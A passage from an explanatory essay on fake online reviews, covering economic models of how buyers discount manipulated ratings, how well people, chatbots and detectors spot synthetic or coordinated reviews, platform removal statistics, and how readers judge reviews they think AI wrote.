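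As a rough example, suppose each fake review carried a 1% chance of a suspension that cost the seller $2,000. That would add an expected $20 to the $19.37 cost of each fake, so the seller of the $25 product would need about five extra sales per fake to break even, instead of 2.4. Honest customers would pay nothing extra. The threat would deter only sellers who can't cheaply start again under another name.

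Osborne recommends moving in this direction, with bans, suspensions, lower search positions and warnings to consumers, preferably required by new federal anti-fraud legislation. She also wants social media companies to block the search terms that lead people to the groups, and thinks that teaching consumers to spot fakes achieves little. As of October 2026, Canada's Competition Bureau was still investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews, including whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake ones up. It had made no finding against Amazon.

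## The view that buyers and prices adjust to manipulation

Platforms often remove fake reviews late and seldom punish the sellers, so buyers will keep reading some fakes. On the third view, reviews can still be useful because buyers expect sellers to cheat and allow for it. A buyer who thinks every kettle's rating is half a star too high can subtract half a star from each before comparing them. Sellers then can't charge more for the extra half star, and the ratings still show which kettles are better.

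### When every seller inflates

Economists call this signal jamming. A seller secretly pushes up a measure that buyers use to judge him, and the buyers, who know he has reason to, mark the measure down. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, worked out what follows when firms pay for anonymous messages that praise their own products. Yasui and Yoshimoto (2025), in *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews*, extended the idea to sellers who compete on price. In their model a product's rating is

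R = θ + F + ε

where θ is its true quality, F is the inflation from fake reviews, and ε is the random variation in honest customers' opinions. Buyers see only R. An aware buyer, meaning one who knows how sellers behave, estimates quality as

average quality + λ × (R − average rating)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when honest opinions vary less. Suppose the average kettle deserves 3.5 stars, every seller adds 0.8 with fake reviews, and λ is 0.5. The average rating is then 4.3, and an aware buyer who sees a kettle with 4.7 stars estimates its quality at 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 3.7. A naive buyer, who doesn't know about the fakes, thinks 4.7 is 1.2 above average and estimates 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.2, or 4.1.

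Across all kettles, the aware buyer's estimates average 3.5, as they would without fakes. Yasui and Yoshimoto show that average prices and sales therefore stay the same too, even though the sellers have paid for fake reviews.

Sellers can't simply stop faking reviews, though. If the seller of an average kettle stopped, his rating would fall to 3.5. Buyers would still expect an average product to have a 4.3, so they would estimate his kettle's quality at 3.1. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race". He finds that in many settings, when honest opinions are precise enough, sellers of every quality and society as a whole would be better off if nobody could fake reviews.

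### Whether better sellers fake more

Ratings can become more or less informative when some sellers inflate theirs more than others. For example, a good kettle might deserve 4 stars and a poor one 3. If the good kettle's seller adds 0.6 and the poor one's adds 0.2, the gap widens from 1 star to 1.4, and random variation in opinions is less likely to hide it. If the good kettle's seller adds 0.1 and the poor one's adds 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.3. Dellarocas proves more generally that manipulation makes ratings more informative if inflation rises with quality, and less informative if it falls. Inflation rises with quality when an extra fake review is worth more to a better seller.

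Yasui and Yoshimoto argue that sellers of good products gain more from fake reviews than sellers of bad ones. A better reputation lets a seller both charge more and sell more, so his profit grows roughly with the square of his reputation. Going from 10 to 11 on some scale raises the square by 21, while going from 5 to 6 raises it by only 11. A seller who knows that his product is good expects high ratings from honest customers anyway, so he gains more from the same boost from fake reviews. In this model, buyers who know about the fakes end up better off than they would without them, because the ratings steer them to better products. Sellers make less money because they have to pay for the fakes.

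Yasui (2023), in *Controlling Fake Reviews*, reaches a similar result for a single seller who buys reviews over time with secret refunds, like those on Facebook. The platform takes a fee on every refunded purchase, and the fee grows as his reputation and price rise, so he fakes less. But if two sellers have the same reputation, the one with the better product fakes more. Honest customers will raise his reputation later, which makes a boost today more valuable because it saves him more on future fakes.

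The evidence from Amazon suggests the opposite. According to calculations by He and colleagues, a fake review pays for itself sooner when the product is worse and cheaper to make. Production cost drives this difference, and Yasui's model leaves it out. Yasui and Yoshimoto accept that the limited evidence suggests lower-quality sellers fake more, and they offer an explanation that fits their model. A weak product that is cheap to make can earn a bigger margin than a strong one, so each extra sale is worth more to its seller.

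Yasui also warns that simple correlations can mislead. In his simulation, worse products have more fake reviews overall, even though better sellers fake more than worse ones with the same reputation. The warning is fair for sales data, but He and colleagues base their calculation on costs and margins. On a marketplace where sellers give products away for reviews, fakes seem unlikely to make ratings more informative.

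### Strict filtering and the aware buyer

If better sellers do fake more, deleting fakes can remove useful information. Yasui shows that strict filtering reduces the number of fakes but can make ratings less accurate for buyers who know about them. Fakes also make ratings move faster, because sellers buy them to restore a rating that has dropped. This helps if the site gives old reviews too much weight, in which case deleting fakes can do further harm, but it hurts if ratings already move fast enough. Yasui suggests that a site with many fakes should give older reviews more weight than it would if it had none.

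Strict filtering does help credulous buyers in his model, because it brings their estimates closer to the truth as long as sellers are posting any fakes on balance. A regulator may then have to choose between protecting these buyers and informing buyers who discount the ratings. The regulator avoids this choice if worse sellers fake more, because removing their fake reviews should help both groups.

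Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2021), in *Fake Reviews*, argue against platform interference on different grounds. Each review in their model comes from either an honest customer or a faker, and readers know the odds. They find that deleting extreme reviews or merging several scores into one can only make readers worse off. If a platform relabels every score above 0.8 as "very good", readers can no longer tell an honest 0.82 from an honest 0.97, and fakers can still get the label.

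The proof assumes that the platform knows nothing about a review except its content. Real platforms also see accounts, purchases and dates. When Amazon deletes a review because the reviewer's account looks suspicious, it is using information that readers don't have. The result therefore counts against filtering only when the platform relies on wording alone, and language models have made wording a worse guide to which reviews are fake.

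### How an aware reader weighs one review

In the models of Dellarocas and Yasui, sellers pay for fakes. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) drops that cost, so its model is the closest of the group to a world where fake text is free. In this model, quality is a number from 0 to 1, and a review is a claim about that number. Real reviewers know the quality and report it truthfully. Fake reviewers want a sale and can claim any number. A buyer reads one review and buys if her estimate of the quality is at least the value of her best alternative.

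Naive buyers take the review at face value. An aware buyer allows for the chance that the review, m, is fake, in which case it tells her nothing and she falls back on the average product:

estimate = Pr(fake given m) × average quality + (1 − Pr(fake given m)) × m

Suppose average quality is 0.5, a review claims 0.9, and a review that high has a 40% chance of being fake. A buyer who accounts for that chance estimates the quality at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, which is still well above the 0.5 she would have assumed without the review.

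The 40% depends on what fakers choose to write. They can't all claim 1.0, because aware buyers would learn that perfect scores are fake and ignore them. Buyers would then believe a faker who claimed 0.95, so other fakers would do the same until buyers distrusted that score too. Fakers stop switching scores only when every score they use is equally persuasive. Fake reviews therefore spread over a range from some cutoff up to 1, and become more common towards the top.

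If every buyer is aware and all levels of quality are equally likely, the 40% in the example corresponds to a market in which about 12% of reviews are fake. Nobody in that market fakes a score below the cutoff of 0.74, so buyers can take lower scores at face value. Above the cutoff, a review of 0.8 has a 20% chance of being fake, a review of 0.9 has a 40% chance, and a perfect score has a 52% chance. The formula gives an estimate of 0.74 for all three.

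Knapp concludes that fake reviews blend in with real ones, and that a faker may temper his praise or mention small flaws. A reader who dismisses only perfect scores will therefore still trust some fake reviews, and will also ignore some honest ones.

### Naive readers and awareness campaigns

Fakers claim higher scores when some readers are naive, because those readers respond best to the highest scores. If 40% of buyers in the same market are naive, the cutoff in Knapp's equations rises from 0.74 to about 0.81, and the average score in a fake review rises from 0.91 to about 0.94.

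Aware buyers gain from this because they know that every review up to 0.81 is honest and can be more suspicious of higher scores. A campaign that taught more people about fake reviews would push fakers back towards moderate scores. Buyers who remained naive would then face smaller exaggerations, but those who were already aware would find it harder to tell real reviews from fake ones. Knapp proves that buyers as a whole gain from more awareness when naive buyers are very common or very rare, and his numerical examples suggest the same in between.

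He thinks governments may have to run such campaigns, since few others have a reason to. Aware buyers lose from them, platforms profit from sales, and an honest seller who accuses his rivals of faking isn't credible.

Naive buyers also affect what honest reviewers should say. Suppose that 40% of buyers are naive, the true quality is 0.95, and a reviewer wants to help people buy well. If she writes 0.95, naive buyers believe her, but aware buyers distrust such high praise and estimate only 0.71. If she writes 0.81, everyone believes 0.81. This brings the aware majority closer to the truth, which outweighs the harm to the naive minority. Knapp finds that a reviewer with this aim reports quality truthfully below the cutoff and understates it above.

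Fakers then have to moderate their claims too, which protects naive buyers. If all honest reviewers behaved this way, with 12% of reviews fake and fewer than about 48% of buyers naive, buyers would do as well as if none were naive. Few customers think so strategically, and real sites show little sign of such restraint, since their ratings bunch near the top. In the model by Glazer and colleagues, which has no naive readers, honest reviewers help most by telling the truth.

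### The share of fakes

In Knapp's model, fake reviews are free to write, yet readers still learn from reviews. The damage depends on β, the share of reviews that are fake. If every buyer knows that reviews may be fake and all levels of quality are equally likely, the cutoff is 1/(1 + √β). This is also the highest estimate of quality that any review can produce.

| Share of reviews that are fake | Highest estimate a review can produce (average quality is 0.5) | Share of reviews that readers can take at face value |
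|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 68% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.51 | 5% |

The first few fakes greatly reduce the credibility of high praise. When one review in a hundred is fake, even the best products cannot earn an estimate above 0.91. But when a quarter are fake, readers can still take half of all reviews at face value.

Reading several reviews helps more. In an example from Glazer and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a quarter of reviews are fake. One glowing review doubles the odds that the product is good, which raises the reader's belief from 50% to 67%, the most any single review can raise it. A second glowing review raises it to 80%. But an honest review of 0.2, a score that nobody in this example has a reason to fake, then divides the odds by four and returns her belief to 50%. Glazer and colleagues prove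 that readers learn something from every new review as long as some reviewers are honest, though fakes slow learning.

If fake reviews become cheaper to write, sellers may post more of them, which raises the share of reviews that are fake. Readers are harmed by that larger share, so free writing matters little where other costs keep it low. Where nothing keeps it low, the table shows how quickly praise loses its value.

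### Where the adjustment fails

Aware buyers in all of these models know how common fakes are. A buyer who gets this wrong will discount reviews by the wrong amount. Suppose she believes 12% of reviews are fake when the true figure is 50%, and fakers still write the same mix of scores. She reads a review of 0.9 and estimates 0.74, as before. But the review now has an 83% chance of being fake, so the right estimate is 0.57.

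Estimates of the share of reviews that are fake vary widely. The UK government's figure is at least one in ten. Yasui cites a 2018 *Washington Post* report that detection software found 50.7% of Amazon reviews for Bluetooth headphones suspicious, and 67% of those for testosterone boosters. By Knapp's formula, a perfect review justifies an estimate of 0.76 if a tenth of reviews are fake and 0.55 if two-thirds are.

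Buyers also need to know what share of a product's reviews are fake, and an average for the whole site can mislead them. In the earlier example with stars, buyers applied the same discount to everyone, so they marked the kettle down to 3.1 even though its seller had given up faking. Sellers who fake more than buyers expect gain at the expense of sellers who fake less. Glazer and colleagues leave the case where readers don't know the share of fakes for future research, but they note that fakers who post repeatedly would then also try to persuade readers that fakes are rare, so that their later reviews would carry more weight.

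Many buyers may not discount reviews for manipulation at all. Knapp cites experiments in which people put too much trust in advice from interested parties, and surveys in which consumers say they trust online reviews. The prediction that fake reviews do no harm on average doesn't apply to these buyers. In Yasui and Yoshimoto's numerical examples, naive buyers do worse with fake reviews than without them, because they buy too much of the products with inflated ratings. More competition doesn't always help naive buyers. Sellers facing them can post more fakes when products are closer substitutes, although each seller posts fewer as the number of sellers grows.

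In Gandhi and colleagues' simulations of Amazon, sellers compete harder on price when buyers trust ratings less, which offsets most of the harm that mistrust does to consumers. Consumers lose mainly when they believe false reviews and buy worse products.

The view also depends on customers continuing to post. If 88 of a product's 100 reviews are real and 12 are fake, the best review can support an estimate of at most 0.74. If only 12 real customers had written, the same 12 fakes would make up half the total and the limit would fall to 0.59. As the share of fakes approaches one, the limit falls towards 0.5, which is what a buyer would guess without reading any reviews.

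Knapp, like Glazer and colleagues, takes the share of fakes as given. Their models show how much readers can learn at any level of contamination, but not what would stop a seller who can write for free from posting more. In Yasui's model, the seller has a reason to stop, because he pays the platform's fee on every refunded purchase and each extra reviewer is harder to recruit. Those costs come from the purchase and the account, so the claim that buyers can adjust relies partly on the barriers described in the second view.

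## Whether fake reviews can still be detected

Detection matters because buyers need to know roughly what share of reviews are fake to discount them correctly, and sellers risk a penalty only if somebody can tell which reviews they bought. A platform can look for fakes in a review's text or its provenance. Language models make the text much easier to fake but do little to disguise the provenance.

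### What people and chatbots can tell from the words

Meng and colleagues tested whether readers can spot synthetic reviews. They sampled 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 write 25 more. To make the synthetic reviews convincing, they based the prompts on an analysis of 1,000 real ones. The real reviews averaged 30 words and often contained misspellings, so the prompts asked for casual language, uneven lengths and occasional typos.

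The study recruited 300 adults in the UK and analysed the answers of 288. Each participant read all 50 reviews in random order and labelled them real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They recognised 66% of the Amazon reviews as real but only 36% of the synthetic ones as fake. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and more confident participants were no more accurate.

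Participants tended to distrust high ratings. The higher the rating, the less often they believed a real review (a correlation of −0.72 between rating and accuracy) and the more often they caught a synthetic one (0.75). Meng and colleagues call this a "scepticism bias". It led participants to dismiss many honest, enthusiastic reviews and accept most of the synthetic complaints. Distrusting high ratings works poorly on a site where most honest ratings are high.

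Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven chat models: ChatGPT o1, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-Max. Each model judged every review three times. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%, and on average they caught only 9% of the synthetic reviews. Grok-3 labelled every review real, and ChatGPT o1 missed almost all of the reviews it had written. Like the participants, most of the models labelled too many reviews real, and did so more than the participants. They were more likely to accept long, detailed reviews, which made them more accurate on the Amazon reviews but less accurate on the synthetic ones.

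The experiment used only 50 reviews from one product category, and the models date from early 2025. Newer models may do better. The experiment also measured only whether readers could recognise synthetic text. If a seller had paid a person to write one of the 25 Amazon reviews, the researchers would have counted it as real.

### Software that recognises synthetic text

Specialised software detects machine-written text much better than a chatbot does. The detector learns from texts that people have labelled as human-written or machine-written. It scores each new text and flags those above a threshold that the operator chooses. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of machine-written texts it misses.

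Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) with an open-source one on several kinds of writing, including Amazon and restaurant reviews. Pangram's error rates on short texts generally stayed below 1%, according to the technology news site The Decoder, though it missed 2% of restaurant reviews written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two commercial tools performed poorly on very short samples and on text disguised by "humanizer" programs. The open-source detector flagged up to 78% of human text as machine-written. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a false-positive rate of 0.004% on English product reviews, or one in 25,000.

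The reviews that Jabarian and Imas tested were 80 to 130 words long, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, or about three or four times the length of the average review in the Amazon sample. Length matters because many detectors average their evidence over tokens (words or pieces of words), and an average over fewer tokens varies more.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out how much difference this makes. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that flags a share α of human texts n₀ tokens long. If human text gets the same average score at every length, the detector will flag this share of human texts of n tokens:

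1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens will flag 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

Janga and Zhan found the same problem in Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models and needs no labelled examples. A threshold set to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 17% at 50 tokens and 29% at 10. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought false positives back to about 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 22% of machine passages at 50 tokens, compared with 59% at 200. It did better on Amazon reviews, catching 41% at 50 tokens, which is a little longer than an average review.

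The 5% false-positive rate is an average over news, Wikipedia and Amazon text, so the rate on reviews alone may differ. When Janga and Zhan calibrated another detector this way, it flagged 13% of human Wikipedia passages and less than 1% of news. They propose that a detector should give no verdict on texts that are too short, and recommend against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

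### Models the detector has not seen

A platform can't know which model a seller will use, so its detector has to work on models missing from its training data. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on combinations of model and type of writing left out of training, including Yelp reviews. It measured how often a detector would score a random machine-written text above a random human one, where guessing gives 50%. The paper's own detector averaged 89%. Other detectors made by fine-tuning a language model got 82% to 84%, and detectors that used no labelled examples got 56% to 73%.

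Detection results from 2026 vary widely. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) describes a detector trained only on GPT-3.5 and Llama text that caught every sample from Anthropic's Claude, but also flagged 3.1% of human web text as AI-generated. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), one classifier missed 23% of texts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and another, trained on a different collection, missed 3%.

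*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that a classifier tested on academic peer reviews had a detection rate as low as 87.5% when its training data left out one Llama model. With a Qwen model left out, it still caught nearly everything, but its false-positive rate rose to 11.5%. The classifier did well on other unseen models, including GPT-5, but conference organisers couldn't have known in advance which models would cause these errors.

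The best detectors can recognise most synthetic reviews, at least those of around 100 words, as long as nobody has disguised them. That is considerably better than the results of Meng and colleagues suggest. But a platform that relies on wording to detect fakes has to retrain and retest its software as new models come out, and it will still miss fakes that people wrote.

### How shared reviewers expose a seller

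Sellers who buy reviews also leave evidence in who reviewed what. The researchers who tracked Amazon sellers through Facebook groups knew which products' sellers had sought fake reviews. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022), they and two colleagues used this information to train detectors that judge products instead of individual reviews. They compared about 1,500 products from the groups with 2,714 competitors that often appeared in the same search results.

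Researchers drew a network in which each product is a point and a line joins any two products that share a reviewer. Amazon has millions of reviewers, so two ordinary products rarely share many. Sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook draw on a much smaller pool. The Facebook groups had about 370,000 memberships in total, while 6.1 million people had reviewed products in Amazon's home and kitchen category alone. A recruit who reviews a kettle and then a phone case links the two products, and other recruits link them to dozens more.

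One useful measure is a product's clustering coefficient. Suppose a kettle shares reviewers with three other products, which make three pairs. If every pair also shares reviewers, the coefficient is 1, and if only one pair does, it is 1/3. Another measure, eigenvector centrality, is higher for products that share reviewers with well-connected products. Products with fake reviews tended to score high on both.

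He et al. trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. The table compares results for different kinds of evidence and includes a rough assessment of what a fraudster would have to spend to imitate each.

| Evidence | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged | What it costs to imitate an honest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 7% | Almost nothing, since a language model can write varied and fluent text |
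| Timing, ratings, length and similar data | 75% | 14% | Slower sales, because the seller has to give up the sudden boost he is paying for |
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% | Many more recruits, each of whom has worked for few other sellers |
| All of these, plus images | 83% | 12% | All of the above |

The network data were only slightly more accurate overall than the timing and ratings data, at 82% against 81%. The stronger argument for using the network is that it is harder to fake. A seller can change the text and timing of his reviews, but he has little control over what else his recruits have reviewed. The results on wording also predate ChatGPT, and wording may be less useful now if recruits use chatbots.

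Some of the wrongly flagged competitors may have bought reviews somewhere the researchers weren't looking, in which case the method is more accurate than it appears. He and colleagues also tried the method without a list of known buyers. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by network and review data. Two of the groups contained 3.4% of the products and about 70% of the suspected buyers. This is weaker evidence because they identified the suspects with their own classifier, which relies heavily on the same network.

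In a later study, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach against recruits whom researchers had observed independently. Using only public data, they identified 92.2% of these recruits. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews their method found, 87 belonged to products they had also seen in Facebook groups. Their results for Amazon's 2023 reviews suggest that about one in eight verified-purchase five-star reviews, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, were part of coordinated recruitment. These shares are less certain than the 92.2%, because they depend on how often the method mistakes ordinary shoppers for recruits.

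If that estimate is about right, one or two of the 25 "real" reviews in the experiment by Meng and colleagues may well have been paid for, since that sample also came from 2023 Amazon data.

### What account histories and payments add

Account history can reveal careless fraud. The British consumer group Which? found a business that scored 4.9 out of 5 from 974 reviews on Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies. People who had never reviewed anything else gave 91% of its five-star ratings, which is suspicious. A single first-time reviewer is not suspicious, because more than 23 million people posted their first Trustpilot review in 2025, equal to about a third of all the reviews submitted that year.

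Sellers who hire established reviewers, as those on Facebook did, are harder to catch. The survey *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes research in which fake reviewers behaved individually much like everyone else, and were easier to identify by their links to other accounts. It also reports that several fake reviewers often review the same set of products within a short time. He et al. suggest that platforms tend to be more cautious with new users than experienced ones, and so may overlook experienced reviewers who post many fakes. A fraudster without an old account must pay somebody who has one or spend years building one.

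Payments could be the most direct evidence, although He and colleagues didn't use them in their classifier. In the Facebook deals, Amazon had records of the recruit's order and review, but the refund went through PayPal, so neither company could see both the review and the refund. An investigator with both sets of records could look for buyers who got back the full price plus tax shortly after giving five stars. Sellers can't easily avoid leaving this evidence, because they have to get the money to the recruit somehow. But a platform acting alone may never see these payments, and an investigator would usually need legal powers to get the records.

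### What removal counts leave out

Platforms publish their own figures on fake reviews, and they have private data that outside researchers lack. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million submitted, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). It removed 4.5 million in 2024 and nearly 2.2 million in 2020, when removals were 5.7% of submissions, according to DIGIT. Software made 91% of the 2025 removals, and more than 200 specialists handle complex cases, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026).

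The 91% is a share of the removals, so it doesn't measure how many fakes the software missed. The figure could be that high even if the software caught only one fake in ten, provided the specialists found hardly any others.

The number removed doesn't show how many fakes remain either, because that depends on the catch rate, the share of fakes that the platform finds. If all 7.8 million removed reviews were fake, a 90% catch rate would mean about 8.7 million fakes, with 0.9 million left among the 62.2 million published reviews, or 1.4%. A 50% catch rate would leave 7.8 million, or 12.5% of published reviews, and a 25% rate would leave 23.4 million, or 38%. These shares would be lower if some of the removed reviews were honest.

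The rise since 2024 is ambiguous for the same reason. Trustpilot may have received more fakes, caught a larger share of them, or both. It has warned that fraudsters are using AI to work on a larger scale, but TechInformed reports that it also credited better software for a 53% rise in automatic removals between 2023 and 2024. Any platform may also have commercial reasons to report a high number.

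In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. The company disputed the findings and said it would appeal.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI use in 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 that Trustpilot had left up. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones, and didn't try to identify individual fakes. Unverified reviews are easier to fake, so if new models made faking easier, these reviews should change more after a model release.

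In the week after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models accounted for most of the change and also brought short bursts of reviews. The effect was modest and was strongest among businesses with the most and the fewest reviews. Lerman and colleagues think that some firms were using AI to attack competitors, which would fit earlier signs of fake negative reviews on sites where anyone can post.

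They acknowledge another explanation, that Trustpilot's filters may remove fake praise more effectively than fake complaints. Angry customers may also have used the new models to write genuine complaints, which would produce the same pattern if unverified reviewers adopted the models faster. The study can't show how many reviews were synthetic, let alone how many were fake.

### A thousand reviews, a hundred of them fake

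Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms, because honest reviews outnumber fake ones. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 reviews are fake, a contamination rate of 10%. Assume for now that language models wrote all the fakes and none of the honest reviews. The table applies error rates from the studies above and a 1% rate, which is close to Pangram's on short texts.

| Who or what judges the reviews | Fakes flagged, out of 100 | Honest reviews flagged, out of 900 | Share of flagged reviews that are fake |
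|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the study by Meng and colleagues | 36 | 308 | 10% |
| The seven chat models in that study, on average | 9 | 156 | Under 6% |
| Binoculars on 50-token reviews, from Janga and Zhan | 41 | 45 | 48% |
| A detector with false-positive and false-negative rates of 1% | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The human judgments are useless for this purpose, because 10% of reviews picked at random would also be fake. The chat models do worse than random. With Binoculars, the site would delete 45 honest reviews to remove 41 fakes, and 59 of the remaining 914 would still be fake.

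The 1% detector does much better, but its results also depend on the contamination rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 reviews were fake, it would flag about 10 fakes and 10 honest reviews, so only about half its flags would be right.

The assumption about who wrote the reviews makes an even bigger difference. Suppose recruits typed half of the 100 fakes, and a fifth of the 900 honest customers used a chatbot to help write their reviews. These shares are invented. A detector that recognised synthetic text without any errors would then flag 50 fakes and 180 honest reviews, so 78% of the reviews it flagged would be honest. Deleting them all would still leave 50 fakes among 770 reviews. Better text detection can't fix this, because the detector in this example already makes no errors.

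The same arithmetic applies to products. More than a third of the products that He and colleagues studied had sought fake reviews. If only 100 of the 1,000 products on a marketplace had done so, their best classifier would flag 83 of those 100 and 107 of the other 900, so most of the flagged sellers would be innocent.

That makes an automatic ban hard to justify. Such a ban would also give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for competitors' products to get them banned. He and colleagues therefore favour lowering a suspected product's position in search results, which harms an innocent seller less.

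### What measurement would settle it

The pessimistic view implies that the share of published reviews that are fake has risen since ChatGPT came out wherever writing detailed text used to be the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is instead getting accounts and making purchases, the share should have risen mainly on sites where anyone can post. Removal figures can't show which view is right, but an audit could.

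An auditor would draw random samples of published reviews from before and after November 2022, with separate samples for sites that require a purchase and sites that don't. The auditor would then check each review's order, account links and any refund, ignoring the wording. With 1,000 reviews in each sample, an estimate that 10% are fake would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Platforms have since deleted some of the older fakes, so the auditor would also need records of which reviews were on the sites at the time.

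Even a careful auditor would miss some refunds, so it would help to measure the platform's catch rate as well. Researchers already know how to compile lists of recruited reviewers from Facebook groups, and they could check what share of those people's fake reviews the platform had removed. If a platform with Trustpilot's figures had removed 60%, its 7.8 million removals would imply about 13 million fakes, with 5.2 million still up, or 8% of published reviews. This would underestimate the fakes still up if other fraudsters were harder to catch, such as those who control their own accounts and never advertise for recruits.

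Auditors could also use text detectors to track how much of a site's text is synthetic, provided that they measure the detectors' error rates on that site. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did this for web pages by running detectors on control pages from the same population and counting every flagged page as a false positive. The false-positive rates were above the 1% that the detectors had been set to produce on benchmark text. For reviews, the equivalent control would be reviews that customers posted on the same site before language models could write them.

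Since April 2025, UK law has required businesses that publish consumer reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. A regulator can judge those steps better if it knows what share of fakes they catch.

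## Honest reviews written with AI, and whether people keep writing them

The share of a product's reviews that are fake depends on how many honest customers post as well as on how many fakes get through. All three views assume that honest customers will keep posting. A customer writes a review if the satisfaction outweighs the effort, and AI can change both. A chatbot reduces the effort, so people who never used to write reviews might start. But writing a review is less satisfying if readers distrust anything that sounds like a chatbot, or if they read an AI summary instead of the review.

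### How readers treat text they think a chatbot wrote

Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, collected 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of cameras and related products. They ran the text through ZeroGPT, a commercial AI-text detector, and counted each review's "useful" votes on Yelp or "helpful" votes on Amazon. The reviews it flagged as AI-written had about the same mix of star ratings as the others, so they don't appear to be a large batch of fake positive reviews.

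Reviews that ZeroGPT flagged after ChatGPT's release had about 0.9 fewer votes on Yelp, where the average was 1.3, and 4.6 fewer on Amazon, where it was 6.5. These gaps are probably too large, because the comparison includes older reviews that had more time to collect votes.

Knight and colleagues therefore also compared the same reviewers before and after the release. Among nearly 5,000 Yelp reviewers, those whose share of flagged reviews rose by one standard deviation got 0.065 standard deviations fewer useful votes. The whole effect came from reviewers without Yelp's "Elite" badge, which the site awards each year to prolific, well-regarded reviewers. Non-Elite reviewers' votes fell by 0.17 standard deviations, while Elite reviewers' votes didn't change. On Amazon, the researchers could match fewer than 1,300 reviewers, and the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect for anyone.

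The badge result is somewhat uncertain because Elite reviewers differ from others in more than the badge, and in the simpler comparison their flagged reviews did slightly worse than other people's. The detector also identifies AI use only roughly. It flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 2.3% a year later, so people probably wrote around two-thirds of the later flagged reviews without AI.

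The same data show little sign that AI makes people write more reviews. Heavier AI users posted slightly more reviews after ChatGPT came out, but the difference disappeared when Knight and colleagues compared each reviewer with their own earlier record.

Votes can't show whether readers disliked the writing itself or the thought that a machine had produced it. To separate the two, Knight and colleagues showed 292 people Yelp reviews in either the original wording or a ChatGPT rewrite. They told some participants that the customer had written the review and others that ChatGPT had, whether or not that was true. Participants who believed the customer had written the review rated the ChatGPT version about the same as the original. Those who believed ChatGPT had written an original review rated it 2.5 points lower for authenticity and 1.3 points lower for helpfulness, on seven-point scales.

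In a second experiment, 587 people read only original Yelp reviews, with one of three labels. Half also learned that the review was "based on a verified in-person experience". The table shows how much each average rating differed from the average for reviews labelled as the customer's own, with no mention of verification.

| Label on the review | Authenticity, not verified | Authenticity, verified | Helpfulness, not verified | Helpfulness, verified |
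|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the customer | 0 | +0.16 | 0 | +0.21 |
| Written by the customer, edited by ChatGPT | −0.71 | −0.26 | −0.64 | −0.13 |
| Written by ChatGPT | −1.35 | −0.30 | −0.84 | +0.07 |

Verification removed most of the penalty for AI authorship. Among unverified reviews, those labelled as written by ChatGPT scored 1.35 points lower for authenticity and 0.84 lower for helpfulness than those labelled as written by the customer. Among verified reviews, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.14. Readers seem to have objected mainly to the possibility that the reviewer had not eaten at the restaurant.

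The analysis somewhat overstates the benefit of verification because it excludes people in the verified groups who didn't believe the reviewer had really been there. This removed 86 of the 1,174 ratings. A real site would have to convince those readers too.

Review sites rarely label AI text, so readers have to guess. In a third experiment, 286 people rated unlabelled Yelp reviews and then estimated how much of each one AI had written. They judged flagged reviews to be mostly AI-written only 7 percentage points more often than unflagged ones. Flagged reviews scored 0.9 points lower for authenticity when participants suspected AI, and no lower when they didn't. Some participants may have suspected AI because they already disliked the review. Either way, readers who guess this badly will often mark down reviews that customers wrote entirely themselves.

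### When the site prompts the reviewer

In April 2023 Yelp began using AI to guide people as they wrote restaurant reviews. The words "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance" appear above the text box, and each turns green with a checkmark once the reviewer has covered it. The tool writes nothing itself, and reviewers can ignore it.

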